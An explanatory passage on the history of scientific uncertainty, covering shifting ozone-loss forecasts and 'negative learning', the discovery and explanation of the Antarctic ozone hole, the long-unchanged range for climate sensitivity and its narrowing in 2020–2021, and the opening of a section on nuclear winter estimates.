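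The panels assumed different rates of emission, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues give a more comparable series in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter of an international assessment written in 1985. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had repeated one calculation almost every year, keeping CFC emissions at the 1974 rate but using the latest chemistry.

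| Year | Academy reports: eventual loss of ozone | Livermore model: eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | | 14% |
| 1976 | 7.5% | |
| 1977 | | 7% |
| 1979 | 16.5% | 19% |
| 1981 | | 5% |
| 1982 | about 6% (Cicerone's appendix) | |
| 1984 | 2–4% | 4% |
| 1985 | | 7% |

After 1977, most of the changes in predicted ozone loss came from reactions that do not involve chlorine but determine how much hydroxyl (OH) is in the stratosphere. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrochloric acid. It also turns nitrogen dioxide into nitric acid, which leaves less nitrogen dioxide to bind chlorine as chlorine nitrate. So more hydroxyl means more active chlorine and less ozone.

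In 1976 modellers added chlorine nitrate, which they had overlooked, and the forecast ozone loss fell. The next year chemists found that nitric oxide reacts with HO₂, a close relative of hydroxyl, much faster than anyone had assumed. That reaction makes hydroxyl, so the forecast rose sharply. Between 1979 and 1981 further corrections lowered the Livermore forecast from 19% to 5%. Hydroxyl reacts faster than assumed with nitric acid, peroxynitric acid, hydrogen peroxide and HO₂, all of which use it up, and sunlight breaks down peroxynitric acid more slowly than assumed.

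Some people at the time saw that these estimates were unreliable. A British government report from about 1979 expressed doubt that they meant much. Cicerone wrote that it would not be surprising if the estimates kept oscillating, because the outcome below 30 kilometres depended on several compounds that no one had yet detected in the stratosphere.

Sceptics had fair grounds for complaint. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) points out that the predictions fluctuated wildly, and that by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might even increase. Some models showed an increase when modellers combined CFCs with rising levels of methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide. But an unreliable forecast can be too low as easily as too high. The low figure of 1984 also assumed that emissions would stay at their 1980 level, but they began growing again. In 1985 several simple models gave an ozone loss of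 3 to 5% with 8 parts per billion of chlorine in the stratosphere, and 12 to 18% with 15 parts per billion.

### Negative learning

In 2008 Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster proposed the term *negative learning* for a period in which new research moves expert belief away from what later proves true. Ozone was one of their main examples. Between 1979 and 1984 chemists corrected real errors, and their rates for individual reactions became more accurate. But the forecast became a worse guide to the danger because it left out a whole class of reactions.

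The missing reactions take place on the surfaces of particles, whereas the models covered only reactions between gases. Johnston and colleagues noted that hydrochloric acid and chlorine nitrate, the two reservoirs, react very slowly as gases but quickly on the surfaces of laboratory equipment, and that they might also react quickly on droplets of sulphuric acid in the stratosphere. They left these reactions out because no one had measured how fast they would go there.

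Even the modellers' own analysis of uncertainty could mislead. Richard Stolarski and Anne Douglass at NASA ran a model 329 times, each time choosing the reaction rates at random within their margins of error. With CFC emissions at the 1985 rate, the average predicted ozone loss was 6.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. They then kept only the runs that matched measurements of three gases at 25 kilometres. When they did this with 1980 emissions, 125 runs remained, with an average loss of 3.0% and a standard deviation of only 2.2 points. Johnston and colleagues called the method promising. It reduced uncertainty about the numbers in the model but did not reduce model uncertainty. Screening the runs could not have revealed the effect of reactions on particles, because none of the 329 runs included them.

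Oppenheimer and colleagues built a simulation to show how this can happen even to someone who reasons correctly. They used DICE, a simple model of the world's economy and climate, and generated artificial temperature records from a version with an extra feedback that amplifies warming once the world is 1 °C warmer than before industrialisation. An imaginary observer used a version without the feedback and tried to work out the climate sensitivity. After each decade from 2000 to 2040, the observer applied Bayes' theorem:

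new probability of a value ∝ old probability × probability of the observed temperature if that value were true.

Suppose the observer considers only two values, 3 °C and 5 °C, and thinks them equally likely. The true value is 3 °C, but the hidden feedback raises warming to about what the observer would expect at 5 °C. If each decade's data are three times as probable under 5 °C as under 3 °C, the odds in favour of the wrong value are 3 to 1 after one decade and 81 to 1 after four. The observer's arithmetic is correct, but the options didn't include the right explanation, which is 3 °C plus the hidden feedback.

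The *Electronic Supplementary Material* to their paper gives results for four true values of the climate sensitivity. For three of them (1.5, 3 and 5 °C), the observer's range narrowed around a figure that was too high. The observer still forecast too little warming, because the feedback does not act like a higher sensitivity. Errors in forecasts for 2150 shrank as that year came closer, but errors in forecasts a hundred years ahead grew. An observer who trusted these forecasts also cut emissions too little, at an expected cost of $1.1 trillion. The modellers built in the hidden feedback, so the simulation proves that negative learning can happen but not that it is common.

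The 1984 forecasts were about average ozone over the whole Earth, so a hole over one continent in one season does not by itself refute them. But ozone losses outside the polar regions also turned out to be larger than the models had predicted, partly because of reactions on particles.

The low forecasts probably affected policy as well. According to the *Electronic Supplementary Material*, the forecasts, industry opposition, fading public concern, and doubts about the cost of substitutes all supported many governments' decision to wait and learn more. In *Learning about ozone depletion* (2008), Oppenheimer and Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, argued from this case that science is most likely to mislead policy-makers when researchers combine limited observations with simplified models of a complex system.

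### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley, a research station on the Antarctic coast. Ozone was 5 to 30% lower in 1980–84 than in 1957–73, depending on the season, with the greatest loss in spring. They had at first suspected their instruments. They suggested CFCs as the cause, although the best models of the time gave a loss of only 2 to 3% in total ozone above the pole. Johnston and colleagues, who had nearly finished their assessment, wrote that it was "premature" to do more than note the result with great interest.

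The models had not predicted the hole because they placed most of the destruction at about 40 kilometres, where there is little ozone to lose. Most ozone lies between 10 and 30 kilometres. The chemistry of gases also gave no reason to expect unusual losses over Antarctica. In the late 1970s John Noxon had found that nitrogen dioxide drops suddenly towards the poles in winter, but no one could explain this "cliff". Solomon thinks that scientists might have predicted the hole if they had understood it.

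NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring Antarctic ozone since late 1978. Its software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units (the standard measure of the total ozone overhead) as probable errors, because the normal Antarctic level was around 300 and no one had ever seen one so low. The software did not discard these readings, though a popular version of the story says it did. NASA's scientists noticed them in 1984, but data from a ground instrument at the South Pole seemed to contradict them, and the scientists were still investigating when the British paper appeared. The satellite data soon confirmed that the loss extended over roughly the whole continent.

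### Rival explanations and the flights of 1987

Scientists proposed three kinds of explanation. Some meteorologists thought that the returning spring sunlight warmed the polar air and made it rise, drawing up air from below that contains little ozone. This would have created the hole without destroying any ozone. Linwood Callis and Murali Natarajan proposed that high solar activity around 1980 had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone in their own catalytic cycle.

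The third explanation was chlorine, but it needed new chemistry. In 1986 Solomon and colleagues proposed that the two reservoirs react with each other on the clouds that form in the polar stratosphere when it is colder than about −73 °C:

HCl + ClONO₂ → HNO₃ + Cl₂

Sunlight easily splits the chlorine gas (Cl₂) into atoms that attack ozone. The reaction that produces this gas also traps nitrogen in nitric acid (HNO₃), leaving little nitrogen dioxide to bind the chlorine again. This would explain why the hole appears in spring, when the air is still cold but the sun has returned, and why it is worse in the Antarctic, which is colder than the Arctic.

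One remaining problem was that the original cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at the altitude of the hole. In 1987 Luisa and Mario Molina described a cycle that doesn't need them. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide join to form a *dimer*, Cl₂O₂, and sunlight breaks up the dimer, eventually freeing both chlorine atoms. Solomon attributes about 75% of the ozone loss in the hole to this cycle, and about 20% to a similar one involving bromine.

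The three explanations made different predictions that scientists could check with measurements. If air were rising, there should have been more nitrous oxide and other gases from the lower atmosphere inside the hole, but instruments showed that the air was sinking. The solar theory required plenty of nitrogen oxides and the greatest losses high up. But nitrogen oxides were unusually scarce, and the ozone was disappearing between about 12 and 25 kilometres, the heights where the clouds form.

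The chlorine theory required a lot of chlorine monoxide. A ground instrument at McMurdo Station measured about one part per billion at an altitude of 20 kilometres, roughly a hundred times as much as gas-phase chemistry predicted. In August and September 1987, NASA flew the ER-2, a converted spy plane, from southern Chile into the cold, isolated air over Antarctica. An instrument built by James Anderson's group measured chlorine monoxide along the flight path, and another measured ozone.

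On 23 August chlorine monoxide rose steeply as the plane entered the polar air, but there was still plenty of ozone. By 16 September much of the ozone in that region had gone. Ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose, and the two curves looked almost like mirror images, even in small details.

The September flight alone could not have ruled out a confounder, since polar air differs from the air around it in many ways. The August flight makes the evidence much stronger, because the plane crossed the same kind of boundary and found the chlorine monoxide already there, but the ozone not yet gone. With the measured amounts of chlorine monoxide and bromine, the known reactions would destroy nearly all the ozone at 20 kilometres in 40 to 60 days, which is about how long the loss took. Laboratory chemists confirmed that the reservoirs react quickly on ice. After this, few specialists doubted the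 role of chlorine, and the two other explanations had little support.

### A treaty before the proof

Governments did not wait for these results.

| Date | Science | Policy and industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | |
| 1978 | | The United States bans CFCs as propellants in most spray cans |
| 1984 | The Academy's forecast falls to 2–4% | |
| March 1985 | | In the Vienna Convention, governments agree to cooperate on research but set no limits |
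| May 1985 | Farman and colleagues report the hole | |
| September 1986 | An American expedition is studying the hole from the ground | DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, says it would accept limits on them |
| 16 September 1987 | The ER-2 flights are still under way | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel finds losses outside Antarctica | DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs |
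| 1989 | Journals publish the main results of the flights | The Protocol takes effect |
| 1990 and 1992 | | Governments strengthen the Protocol to end CFC production, by 1996 in rich countries |

By coincidence, governments signed the Protocol on the day of the flight that gave the clearest evidence. NASA announced preliminary findings two weeks later. The Protocol required countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. It also provided for regular scientific reviews, so that governments could tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty.

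Historians disagree about how much the ozone hole influenced the signing of the Protocol. According to the *Electronic Supplementary Material*, Maureen Christie, Karen Litfin and Reiner Grundmann see it as a key factor, whereas Edward Parson and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, do not. Emissions were growing again by then, and the 1985 assessment had produced a broad scientific consensus that continued growth would be harmful, which was a reason to act even without the hole. But the negotiators all knew about the hole, and it is hard to believe that it made no difference. Because they did not yet have proof of its cause, the Protocol is poor evidence that governments act only once a dispute is over, although the stricter limits of 1990 and 1992 did follow the proof.

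The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than a hundred scientists organised by NASA, reanalysed the records from ground stations and satellites. In March 1988 it reported that ozone over the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, where most people in rich countries live, had fallen by about 1.7 to 3% between 1969 and 1986, after allowing for natural cycles. Earlier that month DuPont's chairman had told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Nine days after the panel's announcement, the company said it would stop making them.

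The timing suggests that both the evidence and business mattered to DuPont. The company had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when the threat of regulation was receding, and revived it in 1986. It already knew of workable but more expensive compounds. Customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs stayed cheap and legal, but the Protocol gave them one. A large chemical company could expect to do well in the new market, whereas cigarette companies had no harmless version of their product to sell. This probably made it easier for DuPont to accept the evidence, and it certainly made the phase-out easier for governments.

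### Later tests

In 2007 a laboratory result briefly cast doubt on the explanation of the ozone hole. Francis Pope and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory measured how strongly the chlorine dimer absorbs ultraviolet light and found that sunlight would break it up several times more slowly than in the models. At that rate, the main cycle could not destroy ozone as fast as observed.

A former stratospheric chemist writing in Grist called the result the most exciting in the field for at least ten years, but expected it to be wrong. The parts of the existing account fitted together so well that an error in one would have to be exactly cancelled by another error. Even if the result held, the writer thought, chlorine was probably still the cause, acting in some unknown way. RealClimate (2007) likewise argued that doubt about a single step did not undermine the Montreal Protocol, but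 called for further tests because the speed of the reactions affects how ozone will respond to a changing climate. In 2009 researchers in Taiwan measured the break-up of the dimer more directly and found it fast enough for the original explanation, and other laboratories obtained similar results.

This outcome was reasonable to expect. The forecasts of the 1970s had depended on one reaction rate, but the case against CFCs rested on measurements of where and when the ozone disappeared and what else was in the air. An unexpected finding about the dimer could not change those measurements.

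The phase-out has provided another test, since ozone should recover as chlorine declines. The recovery is hard to detect because the weather makes the size of the hole vary a lot from year to year. In 2025 Peidong Wang, Solomon and colleagues looked for a *fingerprint*, a pattern of change that a particular cause should produce. They used climate models to work out how falling chlorine would change Antarctic ozone at each height and in each month, and how much the pattern could vary by chance. Satellite measurements since 2005 matched the predicted pattern too closely for natural variation to be a likely explanation.

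Recovery will take decades, mainly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere so long. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme publish a joint assessment every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in the rest of the world if countries kept to the Protocol.

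## Why did decades of research hardly narrow the range for climate sensitivity?

Forecasts of ozone loss changed almost every year, but the official range for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, stayed nearly the same for more than three decades. In 1979 an American panel put the sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5°C. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same range, although computers and satellites were far better and there were far more climate scientists. The IPCC did not narrow the range substantially until 2021.

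No one can measure climate sensitivity directly, because the oceans take centuries to warm fully and because other gases and air pollution change along with carbon dioxide. Scientists have to infer the number from models, the warming so far and ancient climates. The usual definition leaves out very slow changes, such as the melting of ice sheets.

### Two models and a margin for error

The 1979 panel, nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), began with simple physics. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 more watts of heat per square metre. If nothing else changed, the surface would warm by about 1°C before it radiated the extra heat away. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is also a greenhouse gas, and this roughly doubles the warming. Melting snow and ice then expose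 darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. From these effects, the panel estimated a warming of 1.6 to 4.5°C, with 2.4°C as a likely value.

Charney's panel relied more on two families of three-dimensional models of the atmosphere. Three runs by Syukuro Manabe's group in Princeton gave about 3, 3 and 2°C, and two by James Hansen's group at NASA gave 3.5 and 3.9°C. Only one of the five runs had been published. The panel thought that Manabe's models underestimated the feedbacks from snow, ice and high clouds, and that Hansen's overestimated them. It therefore took 2°C from Manabe's group as a lower bound and 3.5°C, from the more realistic of Hansen's runs, as an upper bound. It then lowered the bottom by 0.5°C to allow for other errors, and raised the top by 1°C because high clouds were especially uncertain. The result was a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a most probable value near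 3°C.

The panel called its bounds "at best informed guesses" and did not say how likely the true value was to lie between them. Its summary gave the margin of 1.5°C as a "probable error". Statisticians use that term for a range with a 50% chance of containing the true value, but the report does not show that the panel calculated one.

### The same numbers with different meanings

The IPCC has reviewed the question in each of its six main reports.

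| Report | Range | Best estimate | Stated probability of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | near 3°C | None |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C | None |
| IPCC, 1995 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C | None |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | None | "Likely", as a judgement |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | about 3°C | More than 66% |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | None | At least 66% |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C | At least 66% (and 90% for 2–5°C) |

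*Call Off the Quest* (2007), a commentary in *Science*, noted that a 66% range leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it. So the 1979 and 2013 ranges may not mean the same thing, even though their numbers match.

The IPCC raised the lower limit in 2007 and lowered it again in 2013. *Why low-end ‘climate sensitivity’ can now be ruled out* (2020), a Carbon Brief article by some of the scientists who later narrowed the range, reports that by 2013 estimates from the temperature record were around 2°C. Studies of physical processes and models pointed higher, and no one could yet explain the conflict. Researchers have since found good reasons to think that the estimates from the temperature record were too low. If they are right, the 2013 change moved the lower limit in the wrong direction, a small case of negative learning.

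### How feedbacks magnify errors

The best-known explanation for the wide range is mathematical. Without feedbacks, doubled carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 1.2°C, a slightly more exact figure than Charney's. Suppose that each degree of warming causes changes in water vapour, ice and clouds that add a further *f* degrees. The first 1.2°C then adds 1.2*f*, which adds 1.2*f*², and so on. The total is

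1.2 × (1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ + …) = 1.2 / (1 − *f*).

If *f* is 0.5, the warming is 2.4°C, twice what it would be without feedbacks. As *f* approaches 1, the warming grows without limit.

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, used this formula to show how an error in *f* becomes an error in warming. They took 0.65 as a typical estimate of *f* from climate models, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The table shows the warming at the central value and one standard deviation either side, both with this error and with half of it.

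| Error in *f* | Warming at the low value of *f* | Warming at *f* = 0.65 | Warming at the high value of *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.5°C | 3.4°C | 5.5°C |
| 0.065 | 2.9°C | 3.4°C | 4.2°C |

Symmetrical errors in *f* produce asymmetrical errors in warming. With the larger error, the high value is 2.1°C above the centre and the low value is 0.9°C below it. This is why published estimates of climate sensitivity tend to have a long upper tail.

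Roe and Baker also concluded, more pessimistically, that foreseeable progress in understanding feedbacks would not narrow the range much. They had noticed that the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8°C, just above the IPCC's range, hardly changes when the error in *f* shrinks.

The table suggests otherwise, since halving the error lowers the high value from 5.5 to 4.2°C and cuts the distance between the low and high values by more than half. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau made the same objection more generally in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable* (2009). They agreed that feedbacks magnify errors, but showed that the spread in warming shrinks roughly in proportion to the spread in *f*, or faster. They also confirmed that the chance of 4.5 to 8°C stays between 18 and 20% as the error in *f* falls from 0.20 to 0.10. But that chance is a poor measure of uncertainty, because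 as the error shrinks, the band loses probability to the centre of the distribution and gains it from the extreme values above 8°C. The chance of warming above 4.5°C is a better measure. If errors in *f* follow a bell curve, halving the error from 0.13 to 0.065 cuts that chance from about 26% to 10%.

Roe and Armour (2011) defended the long tail, which they found in both observations and simulations. But the tail doesn't justify the pessimistic conclusion, because a skewed distribution can still become narrower. The formula also assumes that *f* stays the same as the planet warms, which is only approximately true.

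Errors in *f* lasted so long mainly because of clouds. Low clouds cool the surface by reflecting sunlight, whereas high clouds warm it by trapping heat, so the net effect depends on how each type changes as the climate warms. Individual clouds are smaller than the grid cells of a global model, so modellers have to approximate them. Charney and colleagues had already called clouds one of the weakest links in the models, and they lacked observations good enough to check the modelled clouds.

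### Anchoring, overconfidence and what the experts expected

Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues proposed a social explanation in 1998. They argued that the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C had become an anchor, a familiar starting point that experts adjusted too little. Scientists could change their reasons for the range and what they meant by it while keeping the numbers, which gave policy-makers something stable to work with. In 1990, for example, the models the IPCC reviewed gave 1.9 to 5.2°C, but the panel kept the old range.

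This is probably partly true. Three IPCC reports in a row repeated numbers that Charney's panel had reached by adding rounded margins to the results of two groups. But the IPCC moved the lower limit in 2007 and 2013 as the evidence changed. Modellers did not simply aim for the accepted range either. *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'* (Hausfather 2018, later updated) reports that about 35% of the models that came out around 2020 had sensitivities above 4.5°C, the top of that range.

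The IPCC's rules are another part of the explanation. *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* (Sherwood and Forest, 2024) points out that IPCC authors review published research and may not do new research. That limited how far they could combine conflicting estimates statistically. Under that limit, keeping the old range was a natural choice, even without any psychological bias.

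Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, rejects the premise that uncertainty stayed the same. He told Hausfather that the 1979 estimate of uncertainty was "way, way too small", given how much Charney's panel did not know. On this view, scientists learned a lot over the next decades, including how uncertain they should have been at the start. This is persuasive, since the panel had only two families of models, neither of which included heat transport by ocean currents. The panel's central value of 3°C still looks about right, but that does not show that the margins around it were justified.

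Dessler's argument is hard to test, because no one can go back and work out what the range should have been in 1979. But later surveys recorded how uncertain individual experts were and how much they expected to learn. In an expert elicitation published in 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists and asked how a large research programme would change their uncertainty about climate sensitivity over 15 years. All of them gave a chance of between 8% and 40% that their uncertainty would grow by more than a quarter. It was reasonable to allow for this if research might reveal processes that the models had left out, as it had with ozone.

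For a similar study published in 2010, Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed 14 climate scientists, all of whom named clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future warming. Ten put the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C at more than 17%. The IPCC's 2007 range implied a chance of about 17%, if the one-in-three chance that the true value lay outside the range was split evenly between the two sides. Most of the scientists expected only modest reductions in their uncertainty over the next 20 years. The IPCC halved the width of its range 11 years later, somewhat faster progress than they expected, though a panel's range differs from the uncertainty of its individual members.

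### Combining three lines of evidence

Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, a group of 25 scientists whose work began at a 2015 workshop, narrowed the range in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020). They estimated a 66% probability range of 2.6 to 3.9°C. Their estimate is for a closely related quantity, based on the first 150 years of warming after a sudden rise in carbon dioxide, which is easier to calculate than the final warming and usually slightly lower.

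They first assessed the physics of individual feedbacks, using satellite observations, theory and detailed simulations. They estimated that for every degree of warming the Earth sends about 1.3 more watts per square metre into space, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Dividing the 4 watts per square metre from doubled carbon dioxide by 1.3 gives about 3.1°C of warming. Raising or lowering the 1.3 by one standard deviation gives 2.3 or 4.7°C.

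The temperature record since the nineteenth century was the second line. The basic calculation is

sensitivity = 4 × warming so far / (total forcing − heat still being absorbed),

where *forcing* is the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases, pollution and other outside influences. Suppose that the world has warmed by 0.8°C, the forcing is 2 watts per square metre and the oceans are absorbing 0.6. The sensitivity is then about 2.3°C. But tiny particles of pollution, called aerosols, reflect sunlight and have hidden some of the warming. If they cool the planet by 0.5 watts more than assumed, the forcing is only 1.5 and the answer rises to 3.6°C. So the record is good evidence against very low values, because the world has already warmed by about 1°C before carbon dioxide has doubled, but it cannot rule out high ones.

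The record can also mislead because feedbacks vary in strength depending on where the ocean warms (the *pattern effect*). In recent decades, the pattern of warming has favoured clouds that reflect sunlight. Hausfather describes a test in which Kate Marvel and colleagues applied the historical method to climate models whose true sensitivities they knew. The true average was 3.1°C, but the method gave 2.3°C, and only 1.8°C with versions of the models that followed the observed sea temperatures. This is the main reason to think the low estimates of around 2013 were biased.

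Ancient climates supplied the third line. About 20,000 years ago, at the coldest point of the last ice age, the Earth was roughly 5°C colder than before industrialisation. Sherwood and colleagues added up the causes:

| Cause | Change in forcing (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|
| Less carbon dioxide | −2.3 |
| Ice sheets reflecting sunlight | −3.2 |
| Less methane and nitrous oxide | −0.9 |
| Less vegetation | −1.1 |
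| More dust in the air | −1.0 |
| Total | −8.4 |

The total comes from unrounded figures. If 8.4 watts changed the temperature by 5°C, then 4 watts would change it by about 2.4°C. Corrections for slow processes and for differences between cold and warm climates raise the estimate to 2.5°C. A warm period about three million years ago gives an estimate of 3.2°C. The ice age is the strongest single piece of evidence against a very high sensitivity, because a very high sensitivity would have made the planet even colder than it was.

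Sherwood and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to combine the three lines of evidence. For each possible sensitivity, they multiplied the probabilities of observing each line of evidence if that value were true. A value that fits one line but conflicts with another therefore ends up with a low probability.

Multiplying the likelihoods from different lines of evidence is valid only if their errors are independent. Suppose that three methods each give 3°C with a standard error of 1°C. If their errors are independent, the combined standard error is 1/√3, or about 0.6°C. If all three share the same error, perhaps because they rely on the same faulty treatment of clouds, the combined standard error is still 1°C, the same as for one method.

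The three lines of evidence share some sources of error, since all of them use climate models in some way. Sherwood and colleagues looked for errors that would push two lines in the same direction, and found one that seemed important. Models might be wrong about how the oceans will eventually warm, which would bias both the feedback estimates and the corrected temperature record towards high values. When they allowed for this, the 90% range from those two lines widened only slightly, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C. They also repeated the calculation with some of the evidence left out.

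| Evidence used | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| Without feedback studies | 2.4–4.1°C | 2.0–5.2°C |
| Without the temperature record | 2.3–3.7°C | 2.0–4.6°C |
| Without ancient climates | 2.6–4.6°C | 2.2–6.4°C |
| Everything, with a different starting assumption | 2.8–4.5°C | 2.4–5.7°C |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the *prior*, the probabilities that a Bayesian calculation starts from. In their main calculation, Sherwood and colleagues started by treating all strengths of feedback as equally likely. In the alternative, they started by treating all values of the sensitivity up to 20°C as equally likely, which gives high values more weight before the evidence is considered. No experiment can determine which prior is right. After these and other tests, the group gave 2.3 to 4.5°C as a more cautious 66% range.

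Gavin Schmidt (2020), a member of the group, remarked in *Climate Sensitivity* that the result was close to what most climate scientists had been saying for years. The calculation is public, so a sceptic who suspects that old expectations anchored this result too can change the assumptions and see what difference they make.

In 2021 the IPCC adopted a similar range, 2.5 to 4°C. Most of the progress since the old range of 1.5 to 4.5°C was in ruling out weak feedbacks. In the feedback formula, the lower limit of *f* rose from 0.20 to 0.52, while the upper limit fell only from 0.73 to 0.70.

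### Arguments for lower and higher values

Nic Lewis, an independent researcher and long-standing critic of high estimates, reworked the 2020 calculation in 2022 and got a 66% range of about 1.75 to 2.7°C. Sherwood and Forest reply that most of the difference arises because Lewis rejected a large pattern effect and assumed weaker cooling by aerosols. Sherwood is defending his own work, but recent studies support a large pattern effect.

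Lewis's case is strongest on the observed pattern of ocean warming, which models do not fully reproduce, so scientists have to judge whether it is temporary. Sherwood and colleagues acknowledged that the pattern might partly be a lasting response to carbon dioxide, which would mean a lower sensitivity. Researchers usually measure the pattern effect by feeding observed sea temperatures into models, and *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) describes limits on what such simulations can show. Lewis's objection therefore cannot be dismissed, although the evidence from feedbacks and ancient climates counts against it.

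Satellite data now also count against a low climate sensitivity. In 2025 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues compared climate models with satellite measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it emits. The imbalance has grown quickly since 2001, and models with a low sensitivity did not reproduce that growth. But part of the growth may come from cleaner air, which reflects less sunlight. Sherwood and Forest warned in 2024 that scientists know the size of the imbalance well but not how to infer the sensitivity from it.

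Hansen, whose model supplied Charney's upper bound, has moved in the opposite direction from Lewis. *Climate sensitivity, sea level and atmospheric carbon dioxide* (Hansen, Sato and colleagues, 2013) estimated 3°C, give or take 1°C. Hansen and a larger group raised the estimate to 4.8°C in 2023 and put it at about 4.5°C in 2025. They argue that the last ice age was about 7°C colder than the pre-industrial climate, and that aerosols have hidden more of the recent warming than the IPCC assumes. They also treat changes in dust and vegetation as feedbacks, not as separate causes of the cooling.

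These choices greatly affect the estimated sensitivity. Without dust and vegetation, the 2020 group's list of causes adds up to 6.3 watts. A cooling of 7°C would then imply a sensitivity of about 4.4°C, but 7°C is at the cold end of the estimates that the group reviewed. Sherwood and Forest also describe a model with a very high sensitivity that simulated much larger past climate changes than the geological evidence indicates. An improved version with a sensitivity of 4°C did well. Hansen's value is possible, but it requires several uncertain quantities to lie on the same side of their usual estimates.

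Other researchers have tried to narrow the range by selecting the models that best match some observation, but the results depend on which observation they use. Hausfather reports that models with realistic low clouds have sensitivities of 3 to 4.8°C, while those that best reproduce natural swings in temperature have sensitivities of 2.2 to 3.4°C. In *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026) used the share of ice in clouds, and their result favours the middle of the range. Sherwood and Forest think the recent studies claiming a narrower range are overconfident because they allow for errors in the data but not for model uncertainty. In October 2026, *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits* still described estimates as generally running from about 2 to 5°C.

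Observing more warming may not narrow the range much if the sensitivity is high. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) simulates how scientists would update their estimates as new records of temperature and ocean heat came in. In the simulation, they could estimate a low sensitivity precisely by the end of the century, but could not estimate a high one well even after 80 more years. A very sensitive climate takes longer to reach its final temperature, so for decades it can look much like a moderately sensitive one.

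### A dispute about size, not about cause

Despite this uncertainty, there is little doubt that humans are warming the climate. In 1979 Charney and colleagues searched for an overlooked effect that could make the warming negligible and found none. The lower limit of the official range has never been below 1.5°C. According to Carbon Brief, the true value could be lower only if clouds had a strong cooling effect that scientists haven't discovered, and if scientists were also wrong about both how much aerosols cool the climate and how warm it was three million years ago.

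The evidence that humans caused the recent warming also does not depend on knowing the sensitivity precisely. For example, a brighter sun would warm both the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, whereas greenhouse gases should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, which is the pattern measurements show. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that humans had warmed the surface by 0.8 to 1.3°C since the late nineteenth century, which accounts for essentially all of the observed warming.

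The Charney report's central estimate has also held up well. In the 40 years after the report, carbon dioxide rose by about 21% and the surface warmed by about 0.66°C, according to The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right*. That is roughly the warming a sensitivity of 2.5°C would produce. The comparison is only a rough check, since it leaves out other greenhouse gases, aerosols and the oceans' delaying effect on warming.

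The size of climate sensitivity still matters for policy. One economic study estimated that halving the uncertainty would be worth about $10 trillion, on the optimistic assumption that governments would respond perfectly to the information. But according to research by Joeri Rogelj and colleagues that Hausfather cites, even a sensitivity close to 2°C would give the world only about a decade longer to stop adding carbon dioxide to the air and still meet the goals of the Paris climate agreement.

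## Why is nuclear winter still disputed after forty years?

Researchers can't check their models of nuclear winter against a real case, as climate sensitivity researchers can with the warming already under way, because no one has ever burned dozens of cities within a few days. Scientists on both sides agree that enough soot in the stratosphere would chill the whole planet for years and cause famine even in countries far from the fighting, but they disagree about how much soot from such fires would get there.

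### From bombs to failed harvests

The flash of a nuclear explosion over a city starts fires, and the blast starts more by breaking gas lines. Hot air carries soot from the fires upwards. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the stratosphere has almost no rain, so soot that reaches it can stay for years while winds spread it around the world. The soot absorbs sunlight that would otherwise warm the ground. The surface cools, rainfall declines, growing seasons shorten and harvests fail.

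Researchers estimate the soot by multiplying several uncertain numbers. Take a war in which 100 bombs the size of the Hiroshima bomb each burn 13 square kilometres, the area that burned at Hiroshima. Suppose that each square kilometre holds 500,000 tonnes of burnable material, that half of it burns, that 3% of what burns becomes soot, and that half of the soot reaches the stratosphere. The result is

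1,300 × 500,000 × 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.5 ≈ 4.9 million tonnes.

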